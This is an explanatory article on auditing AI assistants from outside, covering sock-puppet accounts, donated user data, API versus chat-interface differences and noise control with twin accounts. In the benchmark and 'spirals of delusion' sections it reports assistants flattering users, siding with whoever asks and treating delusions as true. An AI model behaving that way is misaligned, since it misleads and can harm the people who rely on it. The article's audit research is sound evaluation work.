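# Auditing AI assistants from outside with sock-puppet accounts and donated user data

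## What is an algorithm audit, and which designs are there?

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of a computer system from outside. The auditor submits inputs or collects those of real users, records the outputs, and infers from many such pairs how the system behaves. Researchers have audited search engines, online shops, advertising systems and social-media feeds this way since about 2012. More recently they have begun to audit AI assistants, consumer products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In these products, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) answers whatever a user types. An assistant can give two people different answers to the same question, and normally neither would know. Whether an outside auditor can detect such differences depends largely on the audit's design, and most designs now in use predate the assistants.

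### Housing tests and invented résumés

Algorithm audits grew out of research on discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who devised the first audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In an in-person audit, researchers hire testers who apply for the same flat, job or mortgage with matching stories and who differ, as far as possible, in only one trait. However, two people never differ in race alone. Testers also tend to know what the researchers suspect, and a tester who expects a cold reception may help cause it.

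Audits that use invented documents avoid most of this. *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2021 monograph by Metaxa, Park and colleagues that shares its main title with the 2014 paper, describes the classic case. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with made-up résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones, and counted the callbacks. The white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks, and the gap was about the same in every industry they studied. The inference depends on random assignment. If names are assigned to employers at random, the two groups of employers differ only by chance, and those differences average out as the number of applications grows, so a gap that remains must come from the name.

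None of those employers agreed to take part. In an audit study, researchers deceive the people they test and waste some of their time, which is acceptable in research only because the question matters. Sandvig and colleagues recall that in 2001 a Columbia business professor sent New York restaurants a false complaint of food poisoning to study customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

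Researchers later extended audits from employers to software. In 2012 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name and saw an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?", although she had no arrest record. She then collected the ads that Google showed for more than 2,000 real names. Metaxa and colleagues report that these ads were up to 25 percent more likely to hint at an arrest when the name probably belonged to a Black person. The data could not show why. Advertisers might have aimed the arrest wording at those names, or Google's software might have picked it because people clicked on it more often when it appeared with those names. Both explanations predict the same pages, and an audit limited to inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between causes that produce the same outputs.

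Algorithm audits also usually target a single named platform, whereas housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords as a group. Sandvig and colleagues expected the work to resemble investigative reporting more than a representative survey. They predicted that researchers would have to build special software for each platform and that the companies would resist.

### Five designs

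The 2014 paper describes five ways to run such a test. They differ mainly in who sends the input, which largely determines what a result can prove.

| Design | Who sends the input | What the researcher controls | What the researcher sees | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Nobody has to | Nothing on the live platform | The program itself | Shows the rules, seldom their effects on people |
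| Noninvasive user audit | Ordinary users, as they please | Whom to recruit | What users report or hand over | No |
| Scraping audit | A researcher's script | The requests | Pages or data sent in reply | No, according to the 2014 paper |
| Sock-puppet audit | Programs posing as users | The traits, behaviour and requests of each account | What each account receives | Yes, for whatever the researcher assigns at random |
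| Crowdsourced audit | Recruited people | The requests, and who makes them | Results that the people send back | For the assigned requests, but not for traits the people bring along |

The code audit had a precedent in aviation. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents, and adjusted its display so that American's own flights tended to appear first. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule that gave anyone who asked the right to see the current criteria for ordering flights. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this remedy would work for the internet. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers game it. An auditor may also learn little from reading the code. A discriminatory program is unlikely to contain a line that mentions race, and its behaviour depends on the personal data it processes. When the discussion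 site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did.

In a noninvasive user audit, researchers don't interact with the platform themselves. They survey its users about what they saw or ask them to share their searches and results. Researchers don't assign anything at random, so if poorer users get worse search results, the cause may be the platform, what those users search for, or some other difference between them and richer users. The sample has to include enough people from every group of interest, which is expensive, and many people will not discuss their health or income. People also misremember what they did. Some survey research has found error rates as high as 50 percent when investigators compared people's reports with their actual behavior.

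The authors briefly suggested a way to fix the memory problem. Researchers could collect the data automatically, through screenshots, saved pages or browser plug-ins, which are small programs added to a web browser that can record what its user sees. Data donation, in which users knowingly transfer their own records to researchers, grew out of that suggestion. Replacing users' recollections with records is a large improvement, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem or the lack of random assignment.

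In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests and saves the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* worked through Netflix's web addresses this way and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The script doesn't pretend to be a user, and it may use an API, an interface through which software exchanges data with the platform directly. The authors' main worry about this design was legal. A platform's terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account, often forbid automated downloading. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to a computer but lets the site's operator define what is authorised. A lawyer had told one of the authors that such scraping was almost certainly illegal.

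They also held that scraping cannot show cause, because the researcher manipulates nothing. This seems too strict, since a script can change one word of a request and leave the rest alone. Sweeney's study of names did roughly that, and *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, classes it as a scrape. The objection does hold for anything that depends on who is asking, because a script without an account has no user identity for the researcher to vary.

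A sock puppet is an account that researchers invent and run, usually with software, as if it belonged to a real user. An audit with sock puppets applies the method of the résumé study online. Researchers write a persona for each account, meaning its invented traits and past behaviour, assign the personas at random and compare what the platform returns. They can study traits that real people may hesitate to discuss, such as HIV status, sexual orientation or poverty. But the method involves deception. The puppets feed false data into the platform, and enough of it could disturb the algorithm being tested, though Sandvig and colleagues thought a large platform would hardly be affected. The law was again the harder obstacle, and because of it they thought it "unlikely that this design will be practically workable in very many important situations", except perhaps where a company with nothing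 to hide agreed to the test for its reputation.

They called the crowdsourced audit the most useful and promising of the five designs. In this design, researchers recruit testers, as volunteers or through a marketplace for small paid tasks such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to make the requests and send back the results. The authors read the law as stopping a program from acting as a user while letting a person act like a program, a distinction they thought absurd. The drawback they named was the cost of the design.

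Another drawback, which matters more for personalised systems, is that every tester who uses a real account has a real history. Researchers can learn the effect of a question by assigning questions to testers at random. But if they compare the women among their testers with the men, they are again comparing people who differ in many ways. Volunteers could pretend to be someone else, as the paper suggested, but that would bring back the problem of false data.

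### How later researchers revised the list

The forecast about sock puppets has not held up well. Of the 62 audits in Bandy's review, 30 scraped, 16 used crowdsourcing, 12 used sock puppets and 4 examined code. Sock puppets and scraping had both been nearly dismissed, yet by 2020 sock puppets were only slightly behind crowdsourcing, the favoured design, and scraping was far ahead of both. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) extended the count to the end of 2024 and found 176 audits of online platforms. Of these, 87 scraped without modelling any particular user, 48 scraped while imitating users with chosen characteristics, and 32 used crowdsourcing, so imitating users had become more common than recruiting them. Both reviews count only completed, published audits, so they leave out any that lawyers stopped beforehand.

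Some of that shift is a change of labels. Urman and colleagues deliberately dropped "sock puppet" as a category. Platforms have become so complicated that researchers now often use an automated browser just to collect ordinary pages, so you can't tell much about an audit's design from the fact that it used one. They look instead at whether the researchers modelled the behaviour of a particular kind of user. This is a sensible correction, and it matters for assistants because a tester may need a logged-in account just to ask a question.

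Bandy had already changed the 2014 paper's list of designs. He left out studies of how people experience or perceive an algorithm because they examine human behaviour rather than the algorithm's, and this excluded most of what the paper had called the noninvasive user audit. He added the "carrier puppet", an invented user whose actions affect real people. Researchers used this design when they placed a job advertisement on Facebook with gender-neutral targeting and found that it reached fewer women than men. Urman and colleagues call this design repurposing and found 10 cases, all in advertising.

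The most practical revision is *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Its six methods are the code audit, the user survey, the scraping audit, the API audit, the sock-puppet audit and the crowdsourced audit. The institute was writing for regulators, after US courts had ruled in favour of such research, and it worried less about the law than about realism. It considered sock puppets at best proxies for individual users, and crowdsourcing stronger evidence of what people encounter. It separated the API audit from scraping because an API is easier to work with but gives only the data the company chooses to provide, which may differ from what appears on the website.

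In 2021 the institute also described the browser plug-in as the usual tool of the crowdsourced audit, whereas the 2014 list had treated it as a way to fix problems with the user audit. This change blurs the distinction between a tester, who puts the researchers' question to the system, and a donor, who hands over their own record. The distinction is worth keeping because researchers control the question only when they use testers. One of the institute's main examples is Citizen Browser, a project of the news organisation The Markup, which recorded the Facebook feeds of a recruited panel. The panel members used Facebook as themselves, and nobody gave them questions to ask. By the logic of the 2014 list, that is a user audit with better instruments, however many people take part.

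Metaxa and colleagues, including Sandvig and Karahalios from the 2014 paper, moved away from a fixed list of designs. They divide an audit into nine areas of choice, including how to collect data, allow for change over time and measure personalisation. They also distinguish audits from similar tests. A company that shows two versions of a page to two groups of customers is studying the customers, while an auditor studies the system. Unlike a software test, which gives a pass or fail for each case, an audit produces findings only from many cases taken together.

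Little of this auditing experience comes from assistants. Of the 176 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 78 studied search and 13 studied generative AI, with the earliest of those 13 dating from 2023. They suspect that they undercounted audits of generative AI, since people who evaluate language models often use different terms and a search for "algorithm audits" would miss their work.

### What stands between a message and its answer

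A message typed into an assistant's website or app passes through several layers of the company's software before an answer returns, although the user seems to be talking to a single partner. The software joins the message to a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions about how the assistant should behave. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), developers train language models to rank these instructions above the user's own. If the assistant has a memory, the software may also add facts or passages from earlier conversations. The company may route the request to one of several variants of the model without telling the user which. The model can use tools, above all web search, and draw on the results in its reply. Filters may then block or change the text before it reaches the user.

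Outsiders know this route only in outline because companies do not disclose it in full, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Testers also cannot switch off every layer. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the spring of 2026, they could disable web search in ChatGPT and Claude, but in Gemini they had to begin each query by asking the model not to search. An outside test therefore measures the combined effect of all the layers. If an assistant answers differently on Tuesday than on Monday, the company may have changed the model, the hidden instructions or the routing, but the auditor sees only the new answer.

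### Three ways an assistant can know its user

An AI assistant can draw on three sources of information about a user. The first is the wording of the current message. Someone who mentions a night shift on the ward or grandchildren, or who writes in Polish, provides evidence about their occupation, age or origin, and a language model can respond to it even if the user has no account. The second is the account, which can contain saved memories, past conversations and whatever the user has entered in the settings. The third is background signals that the user doesn't type, including the location that a network address suggests, the subscription plan, an age that the company has estimated, and technical traces of the browser. Account-level personalisation refers to changes in answers that come from the stored history or these background signals rather than the current message.

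Switching off memory may not fully stop a platform from tailoring its answers. Wang and colleagues disabled chat history and memory, used newly created accounts on a single network, kept to one subscription plan per company and started each trial in a fresh browser profile. But they warn that a platform could still adjust its answers based on session tokens or the browser's "fingerprint", the combination of technical details that distinguishes one machine from others.

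In ordinary life the three sources travel together. An older user has an earlier birth date on file, a different set of past questions and probably a different turn of phrase. An auditor who finds that older users get more cautious medical answers would want to know which of these the assistant was reacting to. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, give this problem a precise form. Let $S$ stand for the signals that a platform can see or infer, such as a stated age. Let $\pi$ be the user's policy, the rule by which the user acts on whatever appears on the screen, and let $Y$ be the outcome of interest, for instance the share of toxic posts in a feed. Write $m(s,\pi)$ for the average of $Y$ over accounts that follow the policy $\pi$ while showing the platform the signal $s$. The quantity they want is then

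$$m(s_1,\pi)-m(s_0,\pi),$$

the average difference in outcome when the same behaviour comes with signal $s_1$ instead of $s_0$. A comparison of real 25-year-olds with real 55-year-olds changes $S$ and $\pi$ together and cannot isolate it. Most sock-puppet audits have the same flaw, because the script for the "older" puppet differs from the script for the "younger" one.

One study used language models to run 1,120 sock-puppet accounts on the social network X in November 2024. The accounts were based on 14 personas, with 80 accounts each. All accounts of a persona followed the same written description when deciding what to like, follow or ignore, and the researchers varied only the age, gender or location that X could see. Averaged over all the personas, these signals made almost no difference to the content shown. Within single personas, statistically significant effects appeared about twice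 as often as expected by chance, and the same change of signal could shift the content in opposite directions for different personas. Because the feed also responds to clicks, the measured differences include any later effects of accounts seeing different posts and therefore clicking differently.

With an assistant, wording is easier to rule out as an explanation, at least for the first message, because the auditor can send exactly the same words from every account. Stored history is harder to handle, because testing its effect requires accounts that have one. Sock puppets must build up a history, while donors already have years of it. Background signals are harder still. An auditor can buy a subscription and choose a network, but an estimated age exists only on the company's side. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the same difficulty on social media, where researchers often cannot set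 such a trait directly and may have no way to check whether the platform has drawn the conclusion they intended.

Search results are easier to compare than an assistant's answers. A search engine orders pages that already exist, so an auditor can compare two lists of results and count the links that differ. One of the earliest audits in Bandy's review did this for Google and found that, on average, 11.7 percent of results were personalised. A later one found that location had the greatest effect. An assistant writes a new text every time, in a conversation that may run for many turns, each adding information about the user. Two answers may give the same advice in different words, or use nearly the same words but leave out a warning. Both kinds of difference can appear when a single account asks the same question again.

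## Why is it not enough to test the model through the API?

Most researchers who test language models use a script that sends text to a company's API and saves the replies, rather than the website or app that ordinary users see. This makes sense because companies sell API access for automated use, while their terms of service may forbid a script from operating the website. The API also lets researchers write the system prompt, set the temperature (which controls how random the choice of each word is), and often choose a dated version of the model, so another team can repeat the test with the same settings.

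Testing the chat interface (the website or app) is slower than testing through the API. For their audit of three assistants, Wang and colleagues had to build software that operated visible Chrome windows, and someone had to log in to the accounts by hand before each run. The software typed its prompts because one site turned long pasted text into a file attachment. It sent at most 150 questions every three hours to respect the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. Asking all 28,659 questions in the six standard test sets once would have taken about 24 days at that rate, so they used a condensed version with 858.

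All this trouble is worth taking only if the website returns something different from the API.

### The same questions by two routes

Wang and colleagues sent identical questions both ways to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Six covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three covered social bias, expert-level facts and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. They asked each question five times by each route between March and May 2026 and collected about 102,000 answers.

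The researchers' precautions against personalisation stopped old conversations and leftover cookies from affecting the comparison. Changes over time were harder to rule out, because companies update their products without notice. The software therefore prepared each question in every session, for all models on both the API and the website, and once every session was ready, sent them all within seconds. It then stripped the formatting and citations from the website's answers so that one program could score both sets as plain text.

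Answers through the API were correct 3.4 percentage points more often on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse through the chat interface, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The averages conceal a wide spread, as a few of the 63 pairings of system and benchmark show (scores in percent, higher is better):

| System | Benchmark | API | Chat interface |
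|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Avoiding sycophancy | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | Working out which noun fits a sentence | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | Expert-level facts | 63.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | School science | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | Avoiding social bias | 91.5 | 93.9 |

The sycophancy benchmark consists of 100 pairs of posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The second post in each pair reverses the roles, so the writer is in the wrong. A system counts as sycophantic if it tells both writers they did nothing wrong. Claude Haiku did this for about 27 percent of pairs through the API and 56 percent through the website, so an auditor who used only the API would have reported about half the website's rate. This benchmark has a large effect on the overall result, since the average gap across the other eight is only about 2.4 points.

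The website was also less consistent. Repeat agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9 percent through the API and 94.8 percent through the website's chat interface, so repeated answers disagreed about two-thirds more often on the website. An auditor who measured run-to-run variation through the API and then compared users on the website would mistake some of the extra variation for personalisation.

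The systems' rankings only partly carried over from one route to the other. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by score on each benchmark, once for each route, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The mean over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on the expert-level facts, where scores ran from roughly 12 to 63 percent, but 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where every system scored between about 92 and 96 percent. The two routes therefore agreed on large differences between systems but mostly not on small ones. When seven scores are this close together, chance alone would be expected to change their order somewhat.

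### What might cause the gap

Adding the hidden system prompt that a plain API request lacks barely changed the accuracy gap between the API and the website. Wang and colleagues tested this on five of the systems, using publicly circulating copies of the prompts, and the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Agreement between repeated answers did fall to near the website's level. In some cases the added prompt took the API further from the website. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88 percent on a sentence-completion test through the plain API and 91 percent on the website, but 63 percent through the API with the system prompt. The circulating copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts could still contribute to the gap. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing how long the model could reason had a significant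 effect in only one of eight comparisons.

The authors could not confirm that both routes led to the same model. They matched names using the companies' documentation, but a company might run a cheaper variant on its website under the same name. Part of the gap would then be a difference between two models. That hardly matters for an audit of what users receive, because users get whatever the website runs, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to explain the gap or correct for it.

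Their description of the procedure is also slightly inconsistent. According to the main text, they asked every question in a new chat, but according to an appendix, they asked the 200 questions on social bias one after another, with earlier turns still in context. When they reran the test on two systems with a new chat for each question, the scores were nearly the same, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

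Personalisation was off, and in a separate check the researchers found no reliable difference in accuracy between accounts on the same plan, so the gap comes from the product and not from the person using it. Real accounts add further differences, as Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo found in 2025 when 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked their own assistants the same questions.

### Longer conversations

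Single-question benchmarks are a poor imitation of how people use an assistant. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user drifts into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both since superseded, with 14 opening messages on topics such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening once per model through the API and once per model through the website, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the website conversations.

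Two human graders marked each reply for four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and it pointed the user to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The results differed even though OpenAI's documentation said the two API endpoints (the addresses to which a script sends its requests) were for developers to evaluate the models behind the chat product. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website did worse than the API. An evaluator with only API results would therefore have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved its product between the two models. The product did improve, since ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour on the website as ChatGPT-5.

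Fourteen conversations per condition is a small number, and nobody ran the same opening twice by the same route. Since the simulated user responds to each reply, a chance difference in turn two can change the rest of the conversation. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation between their scores of 0.41 for the separate behaviours and 0.52 for the good and bad totals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main results hold whichever grader they use, including an automated one. That supports the broad contrasts, but I would not rely on fine distinctions between behaviours such as flattery and escalation.

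### Models that change without notice

The same study also suggests that the API is an unreliable baseline, because a model's behaviour can change while its endpoint name stays the same. Sam Paech, a co-author, had run the same 14 openings through the API in mid-August 2025 for an earlier benchmark, and the ChatGPT-5 endpoint produced about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In early October, the endpoint with the same name produced more good behaviour than bad, by a margin of the same order. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, which makes it less likely that a change in the test itself caused the reversal. Both endpoints had names ending in "latest", so developers had some warning that OpenAI might replace the models behind them, but they could not tell from the name when it did.

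An assistant's website can also change while its API stays the same. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement starts with accepted ideas about evolution but ends by claiming that ethnic groups have genetic interests that migration threatens. The researchers ran the test four times between October 2025 and February 2026. In the first round, the web version of Grok, xAI's assistant, gave ratings from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, it gave 70 to 75 every time. Its API counterpart averaged about 25 in both rounds.

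Musk had meanwhile reposted a message about new system prompts for Grok, but xAI published no documentation. xAI may instead have switched the website to one of Grok's "Fast" models, which returned 70 to 75 through the API later that month. That would explain the numbers about as well as new system prompts would. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened, and an auditor who watched only the API would not have known that anything had changed.

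By February the positions had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API, while 13 of 15 runs on the website returned only a 0. Gemini 3 Pro's rating was lower through the API (15) than on the website (36). Claude Opus 4.1 had refused to rate the statement in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 every time through the API, whereas GPT-5.1 Chat refused in some of its API runs. So no standard correction would turn an API result into a website result. Every model gave sensible ratings by both routes to two control statements, one from mainstream evolutionary science and one long refuted, so a test made up of such easy questions would have missed these differences.

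Some of the difference in steadiness comes from how the test is set up. Scarso and colleagues set the API's temperature to zero, which the websites don't allow. They also stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, after its results differed by up to ten points from those of the companies' own APIs. Kirgis and colleagues had used OpenRouter for their API conversations, so it may account for part of the gap they found.

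If an auditor studying personalisation tests one persona in the first week of a month and another in the second, a silent product update in between will look like a difference between the personas. Sending all conditions at once, as Wang and colleagues did, removes that error from the comparison. But an audit of a deployed assistant still describes the product only on the dates of the test.

### Auditing a copy

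Some assistants have no public API, so an auditor has to type prompts by hand or build a substitute. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tried both with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported from shoppers, rewrote them in five dialects of English using software built on linguists' data, and varied the punctuation and typing errors. They then entered all 720 prompts in the mobile app by hand.

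Rufus gave worse answers in several of the dialects, and a large share of the failures involved questions that left out the verb "to be". When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong 6 percent of the time. When the question left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), as is common in African American and Singaporean English, Rufus ignored the question and searched for other products 69 percent of the time.

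The researchers made a copy of Amazon's Rufus by giving GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that somebody had posted online as Rufus's own, and ran 1,620 prompts through the API. The copy and the real product agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether an answer expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking for clarification. The researchers could compare only this quality, because the copy had no access to Amazon's catalogue and so could not be right or wrong about a particular jacket. High agreement is also easy to reach if both systems rarely express uncertainty. The worst failure the researchers found, the unwanted product search, depends on a tool that the copy did not have.

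Harvey and colleagues consider it defensible to test a copy when the auditor lacks the resources to test the real product, knows which model it runs on, can query that model, and knows the system prompt. Even then, the auditor should check a small sample of results against the real product and exclude any behaviour controlled by parts the copy lacks. For example, Khan Academy's tutoring assistant does arithmetic with a calculator, so errors made by a copy without one would not show that the real assistant makes them. They acknowledge that Rufus was a poor candidate by these standards, because Amazon discloses neither its model nor its system prompt.

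### A dispute over voting answers

Companies cite the gap between the API and the consumer product when a test goes badly. In October, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* on seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The contractor that ran the test took its prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. On those questions, about one in three of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

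A week later, the US public radio network NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to the article, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had gone through its developer interface. The testers said they had obtained comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, but it doesn't show that the website would have done much better. Anthropic had reported earlier in the year that two Claude models ran a web search for 92 and 95 percent of its own test questions about the midterms, whereas an API request includes no search unless the developer turns it on. Without search, a model has to rely on its training data and can easily get a registration deadline wrong. However, the average gap that Wang and colleagues measured is far too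 small to raise an error rate from one in ten to one in three, though their largest single gap would be enough, and in their data the website usually did worse than the API. The testers' web results are more direct evidence, and if the two samples match, the objection fails. Sending the same questions by both routes at the same moment, and recording the search setting, would settle the matter.

API results may not match what users see in the consumer product. In February 2024, a Meta spokesman called the findings of an earlier test of election answers through APIs "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person would normally experience, as Fortune (2024) reported. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta had put the same prompts to its consumer assistant, where most answers pointed users to official sources. Anthropic said then that its election safeguards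 would reach the Claude chatbot before the API, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. This leaves outsiders in a difficult position, because a company can dismiss any API result as unrepresentative while its terms restrict automated testing of the website.

### Which questions the API can answer

Many businesses build their own products on these APIs, and the API is the right place to test what those businesses receive. It also lets a researcher change one component and hold the rest constant, which no website allows. For example, a researcher can run the same questions with and without a particular system prompt to see whether it makes a model more flattering. To study the effects of wording, a researcher can change a name or a dialect in thousands of otherwise identical prompts and see how that model responds under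 those settings.

For audits of assistants, the API is probably most useful as a first pass. An auditor can cheaply run thousands of prompts through it to find the few dozen on which a model behaves oddly, then test those on the website, where queries are slow. The first pass may miss problems that exist only in the product, like the unwanted searches in Rufus, so it makes sense to send some randomly chosen prompts to the website as well.

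Testing through the API leaves out the consumer account. A researcher can paste an invented history into a prompt and see how the model reacts to it, but in the product, the company's software decides what to store, retrieve and infer about a user. The auditor has to ask from an account to find out how those decisions affect an answer.

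## How can an auditor tell a difference between users from chance?

An assistant may give different answers to the same question even when one account asks it twice. So if an auditor asks a question from two accounts, one with months of conversations about debt and one opened that morning, different answers alone are not evidence of personalisation. The auditor has to measure how much answers vary when nothing about the user changes, and can attribute only variation beyond that amount to differences between users.

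An assistant's answers to the same request can vary widely. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers put 12 requests for brand or product recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, nearly 3,000 times in total. ChatGPT and Google each had less than a 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands twice, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

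Finding few identical lists is weak evidence of heavy personalisation, because lists can easily differ by chance. If an assistant picked five brands at random from ten equally good ones, two runs from the same account would produce the same five only once in 252 times, although on average they would share half their brands. Auditors therefore usually count how many items two lists share, or how often one particular item appears. Even with these measures, a test of this kind can't separate chance from the effect of the information the assistants had about the volunteers unless some of the repeats come from similar accounts.

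### Twin accounts

Researchers who audited search engines solved this problem more than a decade ago by adding an extra account. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), which extends a study first published in 2013, lists the reasons why two people might get different results for the same search without any personalisation. The search engine updates its index all the time, and its data centres may hold slightly different copies. It estimates a user's location from the network address. The company also runs A/B tests, showing some users altered results to learn what they click on.

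An earlier search can also change the results of the next one. When the researchers used a computer in Boston to search Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, the results included the shop's branches in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. They also ran each search from all accounts at the same time, sent every request to the same server and kept the accounts on one network.

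A/B tests and other leftovers remained, and for these they added a control account, an exact twin of one of the test accounts. To test the effect of gender, for example, they opened four accounts, one male, one female, one "other" and a second female. The two female accounts had the same settings and did the same things at the same time, so any disagreement between them had to be noise. If $D$ is the share of results on which two accounts differ, then

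$$\text{personalisation}=D(\text{treated},\text{control})-D(\text{control},\text{twin}).$$

The same subtraction works with real users. Hannák and colleagues paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users two dollars each to run 80 searches through a server that the researchers controlled. Each time a user searched, two scripts sent the same search from fresh accounts. The users' results differed from a fresh account's more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. The 11.7 percent in Bandy's review is this Google figure, so the noise has already been subtracted.

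Most of the personalisation on Google was based on location. Users were shown branches of shops in other places even though all the traffic came from one network address. In the experiments with invented accounts, each running 120 searches a day for 30 days, only the network address and being logged in had an effect above the noise. Age, gender, browser and search histories that imitated people of a certain income or education did not, though the invented histories may have been too thin to matter.

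A control account should match the treated account in everything except the treatment, but the comparison with real users fell slightly short of this. For technical reasons, the users' Google searches were sent unencrypted while the control accounts' searches were encrypted, and Google switched off some personalisation for unencrypted searches. In a week-long pilot, two encrypted browsers returned almost the same set of results (an overlap of 0.998, where 1 is complete), while an encrypted and an unencrypted browser overlapped by 0.95. The researchers judged this difference smaller than the noise, which is true of the order of the results but not of which results appeared. Encryption may therefore account for a little of the 11.7 points, though the missing personalisation would have lowered the figure.

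### When both accounts vary

The subtraction works well for search because twin accounts get nearly the same pages. Assistants vary more, so it can mislead. Suppose a control account gets "yes" to some question 60 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the treated account always gets "yes". Two control accounts will disagree 48 percent of the time, but the treated account and a control will disagree only 40 percent. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives minus 8 points, which would mean that the treated account is more like a control than two controls are like each other.

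Giving the treated account a twin as well repairs this. The auditor then subtracts the average disagreement within the two pairs, here $40-\tfrac12(48+0)=16$ points. If $p_k$ is the probability that the control gets answer $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the treated account does, this quantity always equals

$$\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2,$$

which is zero only if both accounts have the same chance of getting every answer.

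If one account asks a question several times, an assistant with memory can use the earlier conversations in its later answers, and this carry-over doesn't end after ten minutes. Turning memory off for the repeats would remove what the audit is testing. Twin accounts avoid the problem because each needs to ask only once. A real user's account has no twin unless the auditor replays the user's history elsewhere, so an audit of real accounts has to repeat questions and watch for carry-over.

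Identical accounts on today's assistants can score about three points apart. In a side check to their comparison of APIs and websites, Wang, Baumann and colleagues had three accounts on the same plan answer 200 questions about social bias at the same time, three times each. For the Claude and Gemini models they tested, the accounts' scores were within about a point of each other. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9, 93.8 and 90.7 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant, although ChatGPT's came fairly close ($p=0.08$, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 8 times in 100). The test did not match the accounts question by question, which would have made it more sensitive. If an auditor had given the third ChatGPT account a persona and compared it with one of the others, the persona would have seemed to lower the score by about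 three points.

### Eight hundred real accounts

The largest test of this kind on real accounts is a crowdsourced audit from spring 2025. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each group had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, copied 13 questions into the assistant, each in a new chat, and pasted the answers into a survey. ChatGPT users first made sure memory was on.

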